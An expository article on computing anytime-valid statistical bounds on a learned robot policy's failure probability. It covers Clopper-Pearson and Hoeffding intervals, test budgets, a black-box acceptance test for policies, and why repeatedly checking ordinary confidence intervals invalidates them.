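# Anytime upper and lower bounds on a learned policy's failure probability

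## What is being bounded and what the guarantee means

A policy is a rule for choosing actions from observations. Most learned policies are trained neural networks, and engineers use them to steer robot arms, drones and vehicles. These policies sometimes fail, as when an arm drops a cup or a drone clips a wall. A particular policy's failure probability is unknown, and nobody can read it off the network. But a tester can keep a lower and an upper bound on it, tighten both as results arrive, and stop at any time with bounds that still hold. Statisticians call such bounds anytime-valid, or anytime for short.

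Methods for computing these bounds come from statistics and computer science. Confidence sequences, from statistics, use only the outcomes of complete test runs. Model checking, from computer science, starts from a mathematical model of the environment and queries the policy in selected states. A tester without an exact model can combine the two approaches by using samples to build an interval Markov decision process, which gives a range for each probability instead of an exact value.

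### Failure probability

A test run, also called an episode, is one complete execution of the policy from a start state. Before testing, the tester fixes a criterion for whether a run has failed. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance, in which a run fails if two aircraft are ever within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

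Chance enters a run through its start state and through disturbances such as gusts, sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers. Write $x$ for all the random ingredients of a run and $D$ for the distribution they come from. The failure probability of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$p(\pi, D) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\text{the run of } \pi \text{ under } x \text{ fails}\big].$$

Corso and colleagues write the same quantity as the expected value of a variable that equals 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. In principle, one could compute it by adding up the probabilities of all failing runs. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) states that this sum is intractable for realistic autonomous systems because a run has too many dimensions. The probability therefore has to be estimated.

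The $D$ in the formula is easy to drop in conversation, and dropping it is a mistake. A policy has no failure probability of its own. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, tested six robot policies on LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, from two kinds of start. One was the standard start of the task. The other was a state in which something had already gone wrong, such as a lost grasp or a displaced object. The task, the instruction and the success criterion stayed the same. A policy called UnifoLM failed in 1.17% of runs from the standard starts and in 52.00% from the disrupted ones. For another, π0.5, the figures were 5.83% and 35.60%. So even the question of which policy is safer has opposite answers under the two distributions. (The 52% is itself specific to a selection: Li and colleagues kept only those disrupted states from which a set of reference policies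 recovered in 10% to 90% of trials.)

Disturbances matter as much as start states. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran fourteen policies on 8,000 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair had the same start and the same actions until one underwent a single change, such as a moved target or a shifted camera. That change cut the success rate by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. An upper bound of 2% on failure probability under one distribution therefore implies nothing about another, unless we know how the two are related.

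### From a decision process to a Markov chain

Counting failed runs requires only this definition. Methods that use the individual steps of a run also need a model of how the run unfolds, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each action in each state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

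Take a delivery robot in front of a doorway. The model has three states: Doorway, Through and Crashed. The last two end the run. In Doorway the robot has two actions:

- *Go* leads to Through with probability 0.90 and to Crashed with probability 0.10.
- *Creep* leads to Through with probability 0.48, to Crashed with probability 0.02, and otherwise leaves the robot in Doorway, where it must choose again.

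The failure probability in this MDP depends on what the robot does. A fixed policy determines the robot's actions and so turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over next states. If the robot always goes, its failure probability is $p = 0.10$. If it always creeps, it crashes at once with probability 0.02 and stays put with probability 0.50, in which case its failure probability is still $p$. Hence $p = 0.02 + 0.50\,p$, which gives $p = 0.04$.

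### Two kinds of ignorance

Suppose the tester knows all the numbers in the doorway model but has not yet queried the policy in Doorway. The failure probability then lies between 0.04 and 0.10. This range holds with certainty because its ends are the lowest and highest failure probabilities that any policy could have. A single query in Doorway makes the two bounds equal.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, do this for larger models. Let $T$ be the set of states in which the tester has queried the policy, and let $\Pi_T$ be all the policies that give the same answers in those states. The bounds are

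$$L_T = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_T} p(\pi'), \qquad U_T = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_T} p(\pi'), \qquad L_T \le p(\pi) \le U_T .$$

Each new answer removes policies from $\Pi_T$, so the lower bound can only rise and the upper bound can only fall. They meet when the answers have fixed every choice, because the MDP has then become a Markov chain. The bounds hold at every stage of testing, so they are anytime without any statistical work. (Pranger and colleagues bound the probability of staying safe, which is one minus the failure probability, so their upper and lower bounds trade places here.)

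The bounds are certain only for the model. If creeping through the real doorway ends in a crash with probability 0.08 instead of the model's 0.02, and the robot still stays put half the time, the true failure probability of the creeping policy is 0.16. This is outside the bounds, and no number of further queries to the policy would reveal the error.

Now suppose instead that the tester knows the policy creeps but not the probabilities, and can only watch attempts. Any finite record of crashes and safe passages is possible under every crash probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, though very unlikely under some, so data can make such a value implausible but cannot rule it out. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of a coin that lands heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses. Its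 chance of heads probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but the tosses may have been unusual.

Both situations involve missing knowledge, which Kueffner and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty. They distinguish it from aleatory uncertainty, the randomness of the process itself, which testing cannot remove. A tester who knows that $p$ is exactly 0.04 still cannot predict whether the next run will crash.

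*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes certain from statistical bounds in its definitions of soundness for abstractions, which are smaller models that group many real states into one. An abstraction is sound if the real system's behaviour lies within what the abstraction allows. It is statistically sound if this holds with at least a stated probability over the random data used to build it.

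### The guarantee, with and without a fixed sample size

For statistical bounds the tester chooses an error budget $\delta$, the largest acceptable probability that the bounds are wrong. A common value is 0.05. Let $[L_n, U_n]$ be the interval after $n$ runs. An ordinary confidence interval comes with the guarantee

$$\text{for each fixed } n: \quad \Pr\big[L_n \le p \le U_n\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

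A confidence sequence comes with a stronger one:

$$\Pr\big[\text{for all } n \ge 1: \; L_n \le p \le U_n\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The two lines differ only in whether "for all" is inside the probability statement, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out. If a thousand testers each examine the same policy with fresh runs and $\delta = 0.05$, then under the first guarantee we should expect at most 50 of them to have a wrong interval after 100 runs, and at most 50 after 200 runs. These need not be the same 50, so the number who are wrong at some point can be far higher. Under the second guarantee, we should expect at most 50 to ever be wrong, however long they all continue.

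The second, stronger guarantee makes it safe to stop early. A stopping rule is a rule for deciding from the results so far whether to continue. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) shows that the guarantee is equivalent to requiring that, under any stopping rule, the interval at the moment of stopping contains $p$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The guarantee implies this form because intervals that are correct at every $n$ are also correct at the $n$ where the tester stops. Ordinary intervals lack this protection, because a tester who stops on a pleasing result tends to stop when the interval is wrong. The stronger guarantee also permits continuous monitoring with no statistical penalty, as *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (2022) notes.

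*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which concerns moving robot policies from simulation to the real world, uses this same step in a proof to let the test of a candidate policy end by any rule. The proof also requires that the candidate stay fixed throughout the test and never train on its own test runs. If it did, the policy at run 500 would differ from the policy at run 1, and there would be no single $p$ to bound.

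A result such as "failure probability at most 0.02, with $\delta = 0.05$" involves two probabilities. The 0.02 is an upper bound on the robot's failure probability, and the 0.05 bounds how often a testing procedure like this one yields a false statement. Peper and colleagues call this structure a nested guarantee. A smaller $\delta$ makes false reports rarer but does not change the robot's failure probability.

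### Soundness, PAC and usefulness

Bounds are sound if they are correct under their stated assumptions, either with certainty or with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In the statistical case, this guarantee must hold for every value of $p$. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveys tools for statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a system satisfies a formal property by simulating the system. Many of these tools are unsound because they use textbook intervals that reach the promised coverage only on average over all values of $p$. For some values, the intervals miss $p$ more often than $\delta$ allows.

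Soundness alone is cheap. The interval from 0 to 1 is always sound. A second requirement, on precision, leads to the notion of a probably approximately correct (PAC) result: an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

A sound interval of width at most $2\varepsilon$ provides one, with its midpoint as the estimate.

Even a PAC interval may be too wide to use, because its width depends on $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a tester may get the interval from 0 to 0.02, which cannot distinguish a policy that fails once in 100,000 runs from one that fails once in 60. For an aircraft, that difference is critical. For rare events, Budde and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed $\varepsilon$ with a relative error, defined as a fraction of $p$.

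The other option, a smaller $\varepsilon$, requires more testing, and PAC guarantees can take impractically long to obtain. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) describes an earlier algorithm that, on a Markov chain of 12 states, would have to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update. The paper's own algorithm often reached reasonably precise results within minutes. A tester who has only a fixed batch of old data cannot run more tests to gain precision, so the bounds can be correct but, as Kueffner and colleagues warn, still far apart.

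### What the tester has access to

Which bounds are within reach depends on what the tester can observe and control.

| What the tester has | What remains unknown | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs only | The policy's choices and the environment's responses | Statistical, from counts of failed runs |
| A simulator that shows its states and can start from any of them | The transition probabilities | Statistical, from failure counts or from estimated transitions |
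| A full environment model, and a policy that answers queries | The policy's choices in untested states | Certain relative to the model |
| A full environment model and the policy's weights | Nothing in principle, though the computation may be too large | Certain relative to the model, sometimes for many states at once |

One failed run proves that $p$ is above 0, and one successful run proves that it is below 1. Any tighter bound from complete runs alone is statistical. In return, the method requires very little. It doesn't need to observe the system's state, as methods that estimate an MDP from samples do. Kueffner and colleagues note that neither their approach nor the others they review applies when one can observe only the available actions and whether the system has reached its goal.

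A simulator that can start anywhere lets the tester study states that ordinary runs seldom visit, but how much the tester knows about the environment's transitions still matters. In a white-box environment the tester knows the transition probabilities, and in a grey-box environment only which transitions are possible. In a black-box environment the tester knows neither and has to assume a lower bound on the smallest non-zero probability. Without such a bound, and with no time limit on runs, PAC guarantees are impossible in general. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate this with the chance of *eventually* tossing heads, which is 1 if the coin can land heads at all and 0 otherwise. A tester cannot tell which from a finite series of tails. Testing by complete runs avoids the problem as long as every run ends and receives a verdict.

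Access to a policy's weights can reduce uncertainty about its actions, but not about the environment. An analyst can use the weights of a small network to prove which actions it takes over a whole region of inputs. Such proofs are generally out of reach for networks with millions or billions of weights, as Corso and colleagues observe, and testers treat these networks as black boxes even when they have the weights. Even a proof that the robot always creeps would not establish how often creeping ends in a crash, because that also depends on the environment.

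The term "black box" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear what is opaque. Corso and colleagues apply it to the system under test, while Ashok and colleagues apply it to the environment's transitions, and one can be opaque while the other is fully known. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) used language models as policies in small environments with known probabilities. One was Frozen Lake, a 16-cell grid where the agent slips sideways two times out of three and must reach a goal without falling through a hole. Gross and colleagues described each reachable state in a prompt, took the reply as the action, and built the resulting Markov chain. From it they computed failure probabilities of 0.96 to 0.98 for four of five language models, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained policy. These figures are exact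 for the Markov chain, even though the method did not examine the networks' internals. They depend on the language models having no memory and always giving the same reply to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues enforced by fixing the random seeds.

The fifth language model's policy could reach only four cells, so it never fell in but also could not reach the goal. Because the criterion counts only falls, the policy's failure probability was 0, which made it the safest in the experiment by that measure.

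A tester who has a model of the environment can still choose statistical bounds over ones that hold with certainty. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which queries a black-box policy inside a formal environment model and samples runs of the two together, because there may be too many states to enumerate. Peper and colleagues, by contrast, know the control policy and the physics of their system, but not how camera images and the perception network distort the state that the policy receives. They have to estimate that distortion from data, so their bounds on failure are also statistical.

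## Bounding the failure rate from a fixed number of test runs

Suppose a tester has time for 1,000 complete runs of a policy. If every run draws its start state and disturbances afresh from $D$, each one fails with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in the others. A run is then a toss of a biased coin, and the number of failures $K$ in $n$ runs has a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr_p[K = j] = \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{\,n-j}.$$

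The methods in this section assume that the runs are independent, which a later section examines, and that the tester chose $n$ before seeing any results.

### Inverting the binomial distribution

The formula gives the probability of each count when $p$ is known. The tester has the opposite problem, a known count $k$ and an unknown $p$. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson solved it by keeping every value of $p$ under which the observed count would not be too surprising. The upper limit $U$ is the value at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\delta/2$. The lower limit $L$ is the value at which $k$ or more would:

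$$\Pr_{U}[K \le k] = \frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \Pr_{L}[K \ge k] = \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

If no run failed, $L = 0$. If every run failed, $U = 1$.

To see why this works, suppose the true $p$ lies above $U$. The probability of $k$ or fewer failures falls as $p$ rises, so under the true $p$ it must be less than $\delta/2$. Let $k_0$ be the largest count for which that is so. The upper limit is too low only when the runs produce $k_0$ or fewer failures, and this has probability less than $\delta/2$. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the interval misses $p$ with probability at most $\delta$, for every $n$ and every $p$. In practice one gets the limits from a statistics package, as quantiles of the Beta distribution:

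$$L = B\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, k,\, n-k+1\right), \qquad U = B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, k+1,\, n-k\right),$$

where $B(q; a, b)$ is the $q$-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$.

With 3 failures in 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the interval is about 0.0006 to 0.0087. A tester who needs only an upper bound can assign the whole error probability to it, replacing $\delta/2$ with $\delta$, which lowers the bound to 0.0077. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the equivalent lower bound on the probability of success and recommends it as a safe default for pass/fail outcomes.

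When no run fails, the one-sided equation is simple enough to solve by hand. The probability of $n$ clean runs is $(1-U)^n$, so

$$U = 1 - \delta^{1/n},$$

which is about 0.0030 for 1,000 runs. The two-sided interval would give 0.0037, because half the budget goes to a lower limit that is 0 anyway. The tester has to choose between the two forms before the runs. Someone who switches to the one-sided form only after a clean record can be wrong more often than $\delta$ allows.

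### The Hoeffding interval

A simpler interval, which many statistical model checking tools use, comes from an inequality usually named after Hoeffding, though Okamoto proved the version for coin tosses in 1959. Let $\hat p = k/n$ be the observed failure rate. Then

$$\Pr\big[\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

and the same holds for deviations in the other direction. Setting each probability to $\delta/2$ gives the interval

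$$\hat p \pm \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin $\varepsilon$ is 0.043. Three failures therefore give an upper limit of 0.046, more than five times the Clopper-Pearson limit, and a lower limit of 0, since a probability cannot be negative.

Hoeffding's margin does not depend on the number of failures. It has to be wide enough for $p$ near ½, where the count varies most, so it is far too wide for $p$ near 0. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) illustrates the interval with five throws of a possibly loaded die in which one face never came up. With $\delta = 0.1$, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of that face between 0 and 0.55. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for the same throws is 0.45.

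The Hoeffding interval is wider than the Clopper-Pearson interval, and its only advantage is a formula that fits on one line. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the Clopper-Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. For the upper limit, let $p = \hat p + \varepsilon$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is then at most $\delta/2$. Clopper and Pearson's $U$ is the value of $p$ where that probability equals $\delta/2$, so $U$ is at most $\hat p + \varepsilon$. They also show that in the worst case both intervals narrow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. That worst case is a policy that fails about half the time. For a policy that rarely fails, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit shrinks much faster, roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

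### Why the normal approximation fails near zero

Most statistics courses teach neither of these. The textbook interval, called the Wald interval, treats the observed failure rate as normally distributed:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} \qquad (\delta = 0.05).$$

With no failures, $\hat p = 0$ and the interval has zero width. A tester who believed it would conclude that the policy never fails, whether the test had three runs or 1,000. If the true $p$ is 0.0001, 1,000 runs produce no failures about 90% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval misses $p$ at least 90% of the time. For any fixed number of runs, the interval's coverage (the probability that it contains $p$) approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 0.

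Coverage generally improves with more runs, but not steadily. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives the exact coverage for $p = 0.005$, which rises slowly to 0.945 at 591 runs and then drops to 0.792 at 592. The drop occurs because the interval after one failure in 591 runs extends just past 0.005, while the interval after one failure in 592 stops just short and no longer contains $p$. Exactly one failure occurs about 15% of the time, so coverage falls by that amount. Similar drops follow at 954 and 1,279 runs.

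Textbooks usually restrict when the interval should be used, for example to cases where $np$ and $n(1-p)$ are both at least 5. A tester can't check this condition, because $p$ is unknown. Brown and colleagues show that even when it holds, the worst-case coverage of a 95% interval tends to at most 0.875 as $n$ grows. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 raises this upper bound only to 0.926.

As the replacement, Brown and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which computes the standard error from each candidate $p$ instead of from $\hat p$, or one of two close relatives, over Clopper-Pearson. They aim for coverage *near* 95%, and Clopper-Pearson's coverage is often well above that because failures come in whole numbers and the interval must guarantee at least 95% for every $p$. An interval that is a little too short for some values of $p$ and a little too long for others suits a researcher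 who reports many estimates and cares about average accuracy.

It does not suit someone who has to guarantee a bound for one particular policy, because that policy's $p$ may be one of the bad values. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) builds a safety filter for agents with unreliable perception. A later proof requires intervals that contain the true error rates with a stated probability, so the paper explicitly chooses Clopper-Pearson over Wilson. The resulting intervals are wider, which makes the filter block more actions.

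### What soundness costs, and which tools provide it

Budde and colleagues agree, calling an interval sound only if it reaches its stated coverage at every value of $p$. The Wald interval fails this test, and so do the Wilson interval and the other alternatives that Brown and colleagues recommend. A corrected Wilson interval comes close but falls slightly short at high confidence levels when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Okamoto's bound and the Clopper-Pearson interval pass. Two more elaborate methods also pass and give intervals that are shortest in a certain sense, but they are slow to compute and hard to program.

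They then compare how many runs each method needs to estimate a probability to within ±0.01 at 95% confidence. Okamoto's bound needs 18,445. Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701, and only when half the runs fail. The Wald formula, which is unsound, needs 9,604 in that same case. Switching from Wald to Clopper-Pearson therefore takes only about 1% more runs, and most of the increase that might seem necessary for soundness comes from using Okamoto's bound instead of Clopper-Pearson.

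Budde and colleagues found that, of eight statistical model checkers that can work with a fixed number of runs, five had a sound default method for probabilities, and three of those used Okamoto's bound. Of ten tools that determine the number of runs themselves from a target precision, only two were sound, and both used Okamoto's bound. UPPAAL SMC, one of the other eight, recomputes the Clopper-Pearson interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. The interval is sound for a fixed number of runs, but it loses its guarantee when the results determine when to stop. Budde and colleagues instead compute the number of runs in advance from the worst case. Their own tool, MODES, previously used Okamoto's bound for fixed samples and now uses Clopper-Pearson by default.

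Unsound methods can fall short of their nominal coverage even on ordinary models. For expected rewards, where each run produces a number instead of a pass or fail, Budde and colleagues repeated the analysis 5,000 times on each of 44 benchmark problems, with 1,000 runs per analysis. The normal interval's coverage was significantly below the nominal 95% on ten of them, with a minimum of 90.8%. On a small model built with a rare path that carries a very large reward, coverage from 500 runs was about 39%, because most batches missed that path. Batches of test runs can miss a policy's rare failures in the same way.

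### How many runs a target requires

Testers often start from a target: they want to show that the failure probability is below some $p^*$. Suppose the plan is to accept the policy only if all $n$ runs succeed. A policy with $p \ge p^*$ passes with probability at most $(1-p^*)^n$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p^*)} .$$

For small $p^*$ the denominator is close to $-p^*$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so at 95% confidence the budget is about $3/p^*$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table lists the exact budgets alongside the number of runs needed if one failure is observed or if Hoeffding's inequality is used instead.

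| Target $p^*$ | Runs needed, no failures | Runs needed, one failure | Runs needed by Hoeffding, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 15,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,740 | 1.5 million |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,400 | 150 million |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 474,000 | 15 billion |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 4.74 million | 1.5 trillion |

The last two columns are rounded, except for the 473. At one minute per run, the bottom entry in the first column of budgets requires 5.7 years of continuous testing without a failure, so very small failure rates need the other methods described later.

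Tightening the error budget $\delta$ requires far fewer extra runs than reducing $p^*$ by the same factor. Going from $\delta = 0.05$ to $\delta = 0.005$ adds about $2.3/p^*$ runs, which less than doubles the total, while dividing $p^*$ by ten multiplies the number of runs by ten.

A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it rejects many good policies. With $p^* = 0.001$, a policy whose true failure probability is a third of that gets through 2,995 runs without a failure only 37% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a policy would need a failure probability about one-thirtieth of the target. The tester can instead allow some failures by planning more runs, about 4,740 for one failure, 6,290 for two, 7,750 for three and roughly 17,000 for ten. The first allowed failure adds about 1,750 runs and later ones add fewer, with the increment falling towards $1/p^*$, or 1,000.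 As before, the tester has to fix the number of runs in advance, for example "7,750 runs and at most three failures".

### An acceptance test for black-box policies

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies these bounds in a procedure for a buyer who receives a policy from a vendor as a sealed program or a remote service. The buyer can send observations and receive actions but cannot see the weights or the training objective.

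The procedure starts with the definition of failure. A policy can avoid every safety violation by ending the run at once, and it can complete every task while breaking safety limits throughout. GS and colleagues therefore count a run as failed if it misses its goal *or* if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget $d$, which they set to 100:

$$F = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \text{goal not met} \;\;\text{or}\;\; \sum_t C(s_t, a_t) > d .$$

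They applied this to three simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark: a four-legged "ant" with a speed limit, and a car and a simple point robot that each have to reach a goal. For each task they trained four policies, one with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods, and their "Lagrangian" versions add a penalty for safety cost during training. Each policy stayed fixed during testing. Every test condition received 10,000 runs, with a fresh random start and fresh noise each time, and a policy passed if the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound was at most $p^* = 0.05$. The overall confidence level was 90%. Without added noise, the results were:

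| Task | Policy | Goal missed | Safety budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 0.1555 | 0.9751 | 0.9913 | 0.9933 | Fail |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0158 | 0.7972 | 0.8093 | 0.8182 | Fail |
| Ant | TRPO | 0.0146 | 0.9978 | 0.9988 | 0.9994 | Fail |
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.0081 | 0.0000 | 0.0081 | 0.0104 | Pass |
| Car | PPO | 0.0000 | 0.1952 | 0.1952 | 0.2044 | Fail |
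| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.1010 | 0.0374 | 0.1369 | 0.1449 | Fail |
| Car | TRPO | 0.0000 | 0.1970 | 0.1970 | 0.2063 | Fail |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.0164 | 0.0300 | 0.0460 | 0.0510 | Fail |
| Point | PPO | 0.0000 | 0.1060 | 0.1060 | 0.1132 | Fail |
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0580 | 0.0202 | 0.0775 | 0.0838 | Fail |
| Point | TRPO | 0.0000 | 0.1228 | 0.1228 | 0.1305 | Fail |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.0080 | 0.0209 | 0.0287 | 0.0328 | Pass |

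Judging policies on goals and safety together changes several verdicts. On the car task, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy would pass on either criterion alone, but it fails when the two are combined.

GS and colleagues then added noise to the observations, the actions, or both. They used one nine-point grid for Gaussian noise and another for uniform noise, each combining three levels of observation noise with three levels of action noise (0, 0.05 and 0.10, scaled to the range of the signal). A third grid used bounded adversarial disturbances at 0, 0.03 and 0.06. For the car, they added four more grids that varied mass and friction, randomised the physics from run to run, delayed the actions, or changed the layout of the course.

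Observation noise was by far the more harmful kind. On the ant task, Gaussian observation noise at level 0.05 raised the best policy's failure rate from 0.0081 to 0.9198. The PPO policy's results on the same task show why the joint definition of failure matters. Under that noise, its rate of safety violations fell from 0.9751 to 0.0000, so it would look perfectly safe if judged on safety cost alone, but its rate of missed goals rose from 0.1555 to 0.8570.

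The failure criterion also strongly affects the bounds. For the TRPO-Lagrangian ant under adversarial disturbances, the average upper bound over the grid is 0.0323 with a safety budget of 100 and 0.7952 with a budget of 25.

### Whether the error budget covers the grid

With nine bounds at 90% confidence each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be far above 10%. GS and colleagues account for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total allowed error probability equally among the points of a grid. For nine bounds and a total of 0.10, each bound may be wrong with probability at most $0.10/9 \approx 0.011$. The chance that any of them is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so all nine hold together with probability at least 90%, even if some share the same runs.

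The correction changes at least one verdict. The TRPO-Lagrangian car policy failed 460 of 10,000 runs without noise. An uncorrected 90% bound would be about 0.049, which passes, but the corrected bound is 0.0510, which fails.

The 10% error budget covers all the bounds in one grid, and each combination of policy, task and type of disturbance has its own grid. There are thirteen combinations of task and disturbance for each of the four kinds of policy, which makes 52 grids with 516 bounds in total, and the guarantee allows for about five grids that contain a wrong bound. A buyer who compares all the grids to pick the policy with the best certificates needs a single budget for all 516 bounds. Dividing 0.10 by 516 widens the margins by only about half, and the two passes in the table would still pass, with bounds of about 0.012 and 0.035.

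The correction also does not cover noise levels between the grid points. GS and colleagues describe the set of passing points as an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the policy is safe to use. Extending that claim to a continuous region would require a further assumption about how fast the failure probability can change with noise.

Near the threshold, even the results at the grid points are hard to interpret as a region. The TRPO-Lagrangian car policy fails without noise, where its observed failure rate is 0.0460, but passes with Gaussian action noise at 0.05 and 0.10, where the rates are 0.0444 and 0.0435. These differences are about as large as chance would produce. The main text also describes this policy as unreliable under delayed actions, yet in the appendix it passes in seven of the nine conditions with a delay and in none of the three without. A failed certificate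 means that the data did not establish $p \le 0.05$, but it does not show that $p > 0.05$.

For rewards, GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is proportional to the range of possible values. On the car task, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy has a mean reward of 23.35 and a guaranteed lower bound of −276.64. The margin of 300 corresponds to an assumed range of about 20,000, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful in practice.

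An appendix gives the number of runs needed to certify $p^* = 0.05$ at 90% confidence:

| Failures observed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | 45 | 77 | 105 | 132 | 184 | 306 | 538 | 1,202 | 2,275 |

A policy close to the threshold can still pass, for example with 100 failures in 2,275 runs (an observed rate of 0.044), but it needs about fifty times as many runs as a policy with no failures. These figures are for a single test condition with the full 10% budget. On a nine-point grid with the correction, a policy with no failures needs 88 runs at each point instead of 45.

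GS and colleagues suggest using such figures adaptively, adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. This breaks the guarantee of Clopper-Pearson bounds. Suppose a tester does 45 runs and accepts the policy if none fails. After exactly one failure, the tester continues to 77 runs and accepts the policy if there are no more failures. A policy with a true failure probability of 0.05 passes the first check 9.9% of the time and the second another 4.6%, for a total of 14.5%, which exceeds the 10% limit.

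## Bounds that stay valid however often the results are checked

A tester who adds runs after a failure has looked at the results twice and used the full error budget each time. Most testing is like this, because runs finish one after another and someone watches the failure count, which influences when testing stops.

### How repeated looks void an ordinary interval

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how fast the error grows. In one of their cases the data are normally distributed with a known spread, and an analyst checks the result at the 5% level after each new batch of equal size. In terms of 95% intervals, the chance that at least one of them misses the true mean is:

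| Looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one miss | 5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 19.3% | 24.8% | 32.0% | 37.4% |

Failure counts behave much like normal data when there are many failures, so a tester who checks a 95% interval ten times and stops at the most convenient moment can have an error rate near 19% instead of 5%. Ten independent intervals would produce at least one miss 40% of the time. The rate is lower here because successive intervals share most of their data and so tend to be right or wrong together.

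If the results determine when the tester stops, the last interval can be wrong with probability greater than $\delta$, even when each interval at a sample size fixed in advance is wrong with probability at most $\delta$. It is therefore a mistake to apply the fixed-size guarantee to the last interval. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in the correctness proofs of six published model-checking methods.

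With enough patience the error reaches 100%. Let $\hat p_n$ be the observed failure rate after $n$ runs, and measure its distance from $p$ in standard errors, where one standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At any single large $n$, this distance exceeds 1.96 about 5% of the time. But according to the law of the iterated logarithm, which Khinchin proved in 1924, the distance in an endless series of runs keeps returning to almost

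$$\sqrt{2 \ln \ln n} \quad \text{standard errors.}$$

This expression passes 1.96 at about $n = 920$ and grows without limit, though extremely slowly. If an interval always extends the same number of standard errors to each side, a tester who keeps checking will therefore eventually see it exclude $p$.

Kueffner and colleagues prove a general version for all fixed-size intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson's, that contain the observed rate and whose worst-case width shrinks as fast as possible. For $p = ½$ and small enough $\delta$, the probability that such intervals contain $p$ at every $n$ is 0.

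How soon this matters depends on the interval. For Hoeffding's interval at $p = ½$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the expression above exceeds the margin only at $n = e^{40}$, about $2 \times 10^{17}$ runs. Consistent with this, Kueffner and colleagues found no case where existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably. The Clopper-Pearson interval has less slack. They cite Frey (2010), who showed by exact calculation that stopping once this interval is narrow enough breaks the guarantee for some settings.

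### Spending the error budget over planned looks

The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction again, applied to looks instead of test conditions. Before testing, the tester lists the run counts $n_1 < n_2 < \dots$ at which to look and gives look $i$ a share $\delta_i$ of the error budget, so that

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3 + \dots \le \delta .$$

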